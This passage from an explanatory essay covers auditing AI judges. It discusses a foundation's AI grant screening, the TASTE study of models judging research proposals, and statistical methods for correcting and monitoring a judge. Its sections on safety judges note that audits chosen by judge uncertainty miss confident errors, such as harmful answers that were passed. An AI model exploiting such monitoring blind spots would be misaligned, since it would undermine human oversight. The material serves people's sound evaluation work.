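| Rescued proposals that reached interviews | 0 | 1 |
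| Rescued proposals that won funding | 0 | 0 |

In the 2025 round the models flagged 122 of 714 applications, according to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

Because every proposal in the 2022 trial went through normal review, the foundation could see which successful proposals it would have lost by screening with the models. About 80 proposals reach interviews each year, so 116 chosen at random would have included about 17 of those. The 116 that the models flagged seem to have included only one. The models were therefore good at finding proposals that the normal process would reject. But the foundation funded that one proposal, and both human checkers had agreed to discard it.

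The checkers also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged, and two of them would have discarded one that the foundation went on to fund. Both projects looked very different from the usual winners. Models trained on past scores may mark down unusual work, and the checkers may well do the same, because the foundation picks people who know what usually wins. In two years the checkers rescued 65 proposals, none of which won funding, and missed the one flagged proposal that did. These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that the human check is a strong safeguard.

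The checkers worried that knowing a model had flagged a proposal would sway them. The foundation replied that they should rescue a proposal whenever in doubt, because a mistaken rescue only adds a review, while a mistaken rejection can lose a good project. The foundation keeps personal information about applicants out of the models. Before the trial, it looked for gender and geographical bias in its past decisions and found none. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered it a major concern that applicants could not appeal at the time of writing.

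Since 2023, nobody has learned how the removed proposals would have done. The foundation also expected to add them to the training data as examples of weak proposals, so the models could learn to repeat a mistaken rejection, as happened in Redgrave's document review. The foundation could avoid this by sending a few random rejects through full review each year, much like the lawyers' elusion test. If it reviewed ten a year and none reached interviews in five years, it could be 95% sure that fewer than about 6% of the rejects would have.

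### What other funders have tried

The Research on Research Institute's 2025 handbook, *Funding by Algorithm*, came from a project in which 35 delegates from 13 funders compared their uses of AI. Stafford's *Funder experimentation with AI* (2026) lists these uses, including checking eligibility, finding duplicate applications, matching proposals to reviewers and tracking the results of funded work. The project found excellent experiments among only a few participants, and concluded that funders needed more of them to move beyond anecdotal evidence.

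Stafford's examples show that funders vary widely in how they check AI matching of reviewers to proposals. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, staff had independently chosen at least one of the AI's suggested reviewers for more than 80% of proposals. This measures agreement with staff, who may not have chosen the best reviewers either. At "la Caixa", people check 10% of the matches, and about 20% of reviewers say they lack expertise on a proposal assigned to them. A third funder uses a commercial tool and has not formally evaluated it.

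A test at the Metascience 2025 conference used a better standard, the reviewers' own ratings of how well suited they had been to each review. After the organisers had settled the programme, researchers computed match scores for 1,323 reviews. The scores predicted these ratings, but Stafford says only that AI matching may improve on human matching.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes one of two newer trials of screening itself. It reports that on more than 200 past applications, an AI was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the ones that eventually won funding. The AI shortlisted somewhat different projects, and the funder thinks some of these may be good ones that people missed. The test can't show whether they are, because projects that people left off the shortlist had no chance to win funding.

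According to Stafford's *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, the public funder UK Research and Innovation is leading a trial to test whether agency staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. The predictions don't affect any decisions. The results would give AI screening a better baseline than random choice, since a quick human sort might find the weakest fifth of proposals just as well as three models do.

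### Whether AI can judge research ideas

Finding weak proposals is easier than saying which of two plausible ideas is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the harder skill on proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They also recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

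At first the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% where the researcher giving the label was strongly confident. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. More came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

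Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. After they limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, and the worst picked it 41% of the time. The estimate for other human researchers was 77%.

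That estimate comes partly from simulated comparisons. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues took one score from each of two randomly chosen researchers and compared the scores. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could score lower for disagreeing with that person's tastes.

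A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that the humans had discussed their answers and the models hadn't. One of the researchers replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The objection is good because the researchers did little better than chance at predicting one another before discussion. But the models could reason at length, and only Fable 5 consistently benefited.

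### What 92 pairs can establish

If the 92 pairs were independent, a score of 60% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. So the top score alone is weak evidence that any model can do the task.

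There is some other evidence for Fable 5. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not to. This is a plausible explanation for the low score, because accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when the researchers hid the question, but that is a difference of only three pairs.

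The 17-point gap between 60% and 77% has a margin of error of about 13 points if the pairs are independent. They aren't, because the 92 pairs involve only 50 proposals, and some proposals appear in ten pairs. If this overlap halved the information, the margin would grow to about 19 points and the gap might be due to chance.

The low scores are just as uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%, but if all 19 models had guessed, the worst would have scored about 40% on average. Its score is therefore little evidence that it consistently prefers what the researchers dislike. A model that did would be useful, because someone could reverse its answers. Researchers would need about 195 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

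### Correcting the AI's average

A funder can learn something from an imperfect AI judge if people audit a random sample of its decisions. Take an AI that approves 70% of 100,000 proposals. People judge 400 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's verdicts. The AI approved 72% of those 400 and the people approve 64%. To estimate what share of all 100,000 people would approve, the funder can use

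estimate = AI's average over all cases + average of (human − AI) over audited cases

which gives 70% + (64% − 72%), or 62%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023. The audits alone would have suggested 64%, but the AI approved more of the audited proposals than of the whole set. This suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly stronger proposals, and the formula allows for that.

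The formula also gives a narrower range. Score each audited case as −1 if only the AI approves it, +1 if only the human does, and 0 if they agree. If they disagree on 12% of cases, the AI alone approved 40 proposals and the human alone approved 8. The margins of error at 95% confidence are

with the AI: 1.96 × √((0.12 − 0.08²) / 400) = 3.3 points

audits alone: 1.96 × √((0.64 × 0.36) / 400) = 4.7 points

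To reach 3.3 points without the AI, people would have to audit about 810 proposals instead of 400.

The corrected figure describes only the average. From it, the funder can learn that the AI approves about 8,000 too many proposals, but not which ones. Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections also cancel out in the average. The eight proposals that only the human approved imply that the AI wrongly rejected about 2,000 in the whole set, plausibly between 1,000 and 3,900, and correcting the average does not help those applicants.

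The estimate also fails if the audits aren't random. If the funder audited only proposals that the AI had approved, auditors would reject about 14% of them but would never see the AI's wrongful rejections. Subtracting 14 points from 70% would give 56%, which is six points too low. The formula also can't correct for the auditors' own mistakes. If, in 5% of audits, they reject a proposal that they would approve on reflection, the estimate will be five points too low. More audits will narrow the range around the estimate but won't remove this error.

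### How much labelling an AI judge saves

If the organisers give the AI's verdicts the best weight, the number of audits needed for a given precision falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the human ones. In the example r is about 0.74, so they need about 55% fewer audits, a slightly larger reduction than with the simple formula.

Recent studies usually report agreement instead of correlation. For the table, we assume that both the AI and the humans say yes half the time, which makes it easy to convert one to the other. The table's last row comes from *BARC-Bench* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether AI agents had done anything unsafe during 300 attempts at tasks.

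| Judge | Agreement with the human label | Audits saved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in *TASTE* | 60% | 4% |
| Other researchers in *TASTE* | 77% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in *BARC-Bench* | 90% | 64% |

An AI judge could therefore cut labelling by more than half when it has a clear rubric, but barely reduce it for questions of research taste. Judgments of taste take a long time to collect. The researchers in *TASTE* spent about 90 hours in total to produce 92 usable pairs.

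The 64% is probably too high. *BARC-Bench* showed its three human reviewers the AI's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with the AI. The 300 attempts also covered only 30 tasks, so they provide less information than 300 separate cases would.

The judge saves even fewer audits when what is being counted is rare. Suppose 5% of attempts are unsafe, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 9 of every 95 safe ones. It agrees with people 90% of the time but saves only about 21% of the audits.

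### Choosing which cases to audit

Organisers can reduce the number of audits further by auditing some kinds of case more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for this, as the teacher can with her borderline essays. In the funding example, if 20,000 of the 100,000 proposals are borderline and the AI disagrees with people on 40% of those but only 5% of the rest, overall disagreement is still 12%. The best plan is to audit each group in proportion to its size times the spread of the human–AI differences within it. If most disagreements in both groups are cases that only the AI approves, that means about 155 borderline proposals and 245 clear ones out of 400 audits. This reduces the margin of error from 3.3 points to 2.8, which would take about 545 audits if proposals were chosen at random from the whole pool.

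Concentrating the audits too heavily on borderline proposals makes the estimate less precise. With 380 borderline audits and only 20 clear ones, each audited clear proposal would represent 4,000 proposals, and the margin of error would be about 7.9 points, much wider than if the AI were ignored. Li, Zrnic and Candès recommend blending the targeted plan with uniform sampling, which protects against this.

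AI judges also make confident mistakes, which an audit can miss if it selects cases by how unsure the judge is. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) audited judges that decide whether a model's answers are harmful, using 200 answers labelled by people. Ten of these were harmful answers that the judge under test had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, and it was the same one. Among the answers that the judge under test was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones.

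A funder that sent only uncertain cases to a stronger AI would get good results on those but never find the weaker model's confident mistakes, so people also have to audit some of the confident cases. Human labels need care too, since the two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* disagreed on 29 answers, almost three times the number of confident misses.

That study also weighted its results. In one group, 94.5% of all answers were refusals and 5.5% were substantive replies, so it used those shares as weights when calculating the group's overall rate.

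### Limiting wrongful rejections

A funder usually wants to limit a particular kind of mistake as well as estimate an average. Conformal risk control does this by using audited cases to set the AI's cut-off. Let the AI give each proposal a weakness score and reject everything above some level. Lowering that level rejects more proposals, so the number of wrongful rejections can only rise or stay the same. People judge n random proposals, and the funder picks the lowest level at which

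(wrongful rejections among the n + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With 400 audits and a limit of 2%, the cut-off may wrongly reject at most seven of the 400. The chance that the next proposal is wrongly rejected is then at most 2%, averaged over the samples the funder might have drawn. An unlucky sample can still produce a cut-off that does worse. The guarantee also covers all proposals together, so the rate in one field could be much higher.

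The extra 1 in the formula stands for the unseen next case, and it prevents a small audit from supporting a very low limit on the error rate. Even if an audit of 400 cases finds no mistakes, it can't support a limit below 1 in 401, or about 0.25%.

For a funder like "la Caixa", a limit on lost winners of 2% of all proposals is far too high, because only about 6% of proposals win and the limit could allow a third of them to be lost. It would be better to set the limit as a share of the proposals that would have won. If the foundation funds about 30 projects a year, one year's results can't support a limit below 1 in 31, or 3.2%. In 2022 the models and checkers together would have lost one winner, which would support a limit of about 6.5% if the foundation had used this rule.

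All of this assumes that future proposals resemble the audited ones. A new research field, a change in the application form, or applicants who use AI to imitate past winners can make that assumption false. The foundation retrains its models every year, and each new version needs its own audit.

### Monitoring that allows repeated looks

Organisers who test every week whether the AI has got worse face the same problem as lawyers who keep testing a review until it passes. If each test uses fresh cases and has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Lewis and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't solve this problem for weekly testing, because it works only for a review that ends.

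For an AI that keeps running, organisers can keep a running score that works like a bet. Say they accept disagreement on up to 12% of cases and want to know if it rises to about 20%. The score starts at 1. After each random audit they multiply it by

0.20 / 0.12 = 1.67 if the human and the AI disagree

0.80 / 0.88 = 0.91 if they agree

If the true disagreement rate is 12% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, because 0.12 × 1.67 + 0.88 × 0.91 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. People can therefore check it after every audit and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

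If disagreement is 20% from the start, the score typically takes about 115 audits to reach 20 and trigger the alarm. At 30% disagreement, it takes about 35. The score keeps shrinking while disagreement is low, so the test is slower to detect a rise that comes after a long period of low disagreement. After 200 audits at 12% disagreement, the score will typically be about 0.01, and a rise to 20% disagreement would then take nearly 300 audits to trigger the alarm. Organisers can restart the score every few months, though each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

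An alarm shows that the AI and the auditors disagree more than before, but either could have changed. New auditors may be stricter, or experienced ones may have changed their minds about what makes a good proposal. Organisers can find out by mixing a few already judged proposals into each batch. If the auditors now judge those differently, retraining the AI on their latest answers may be right, but only after the organisers have decided which standard they want.
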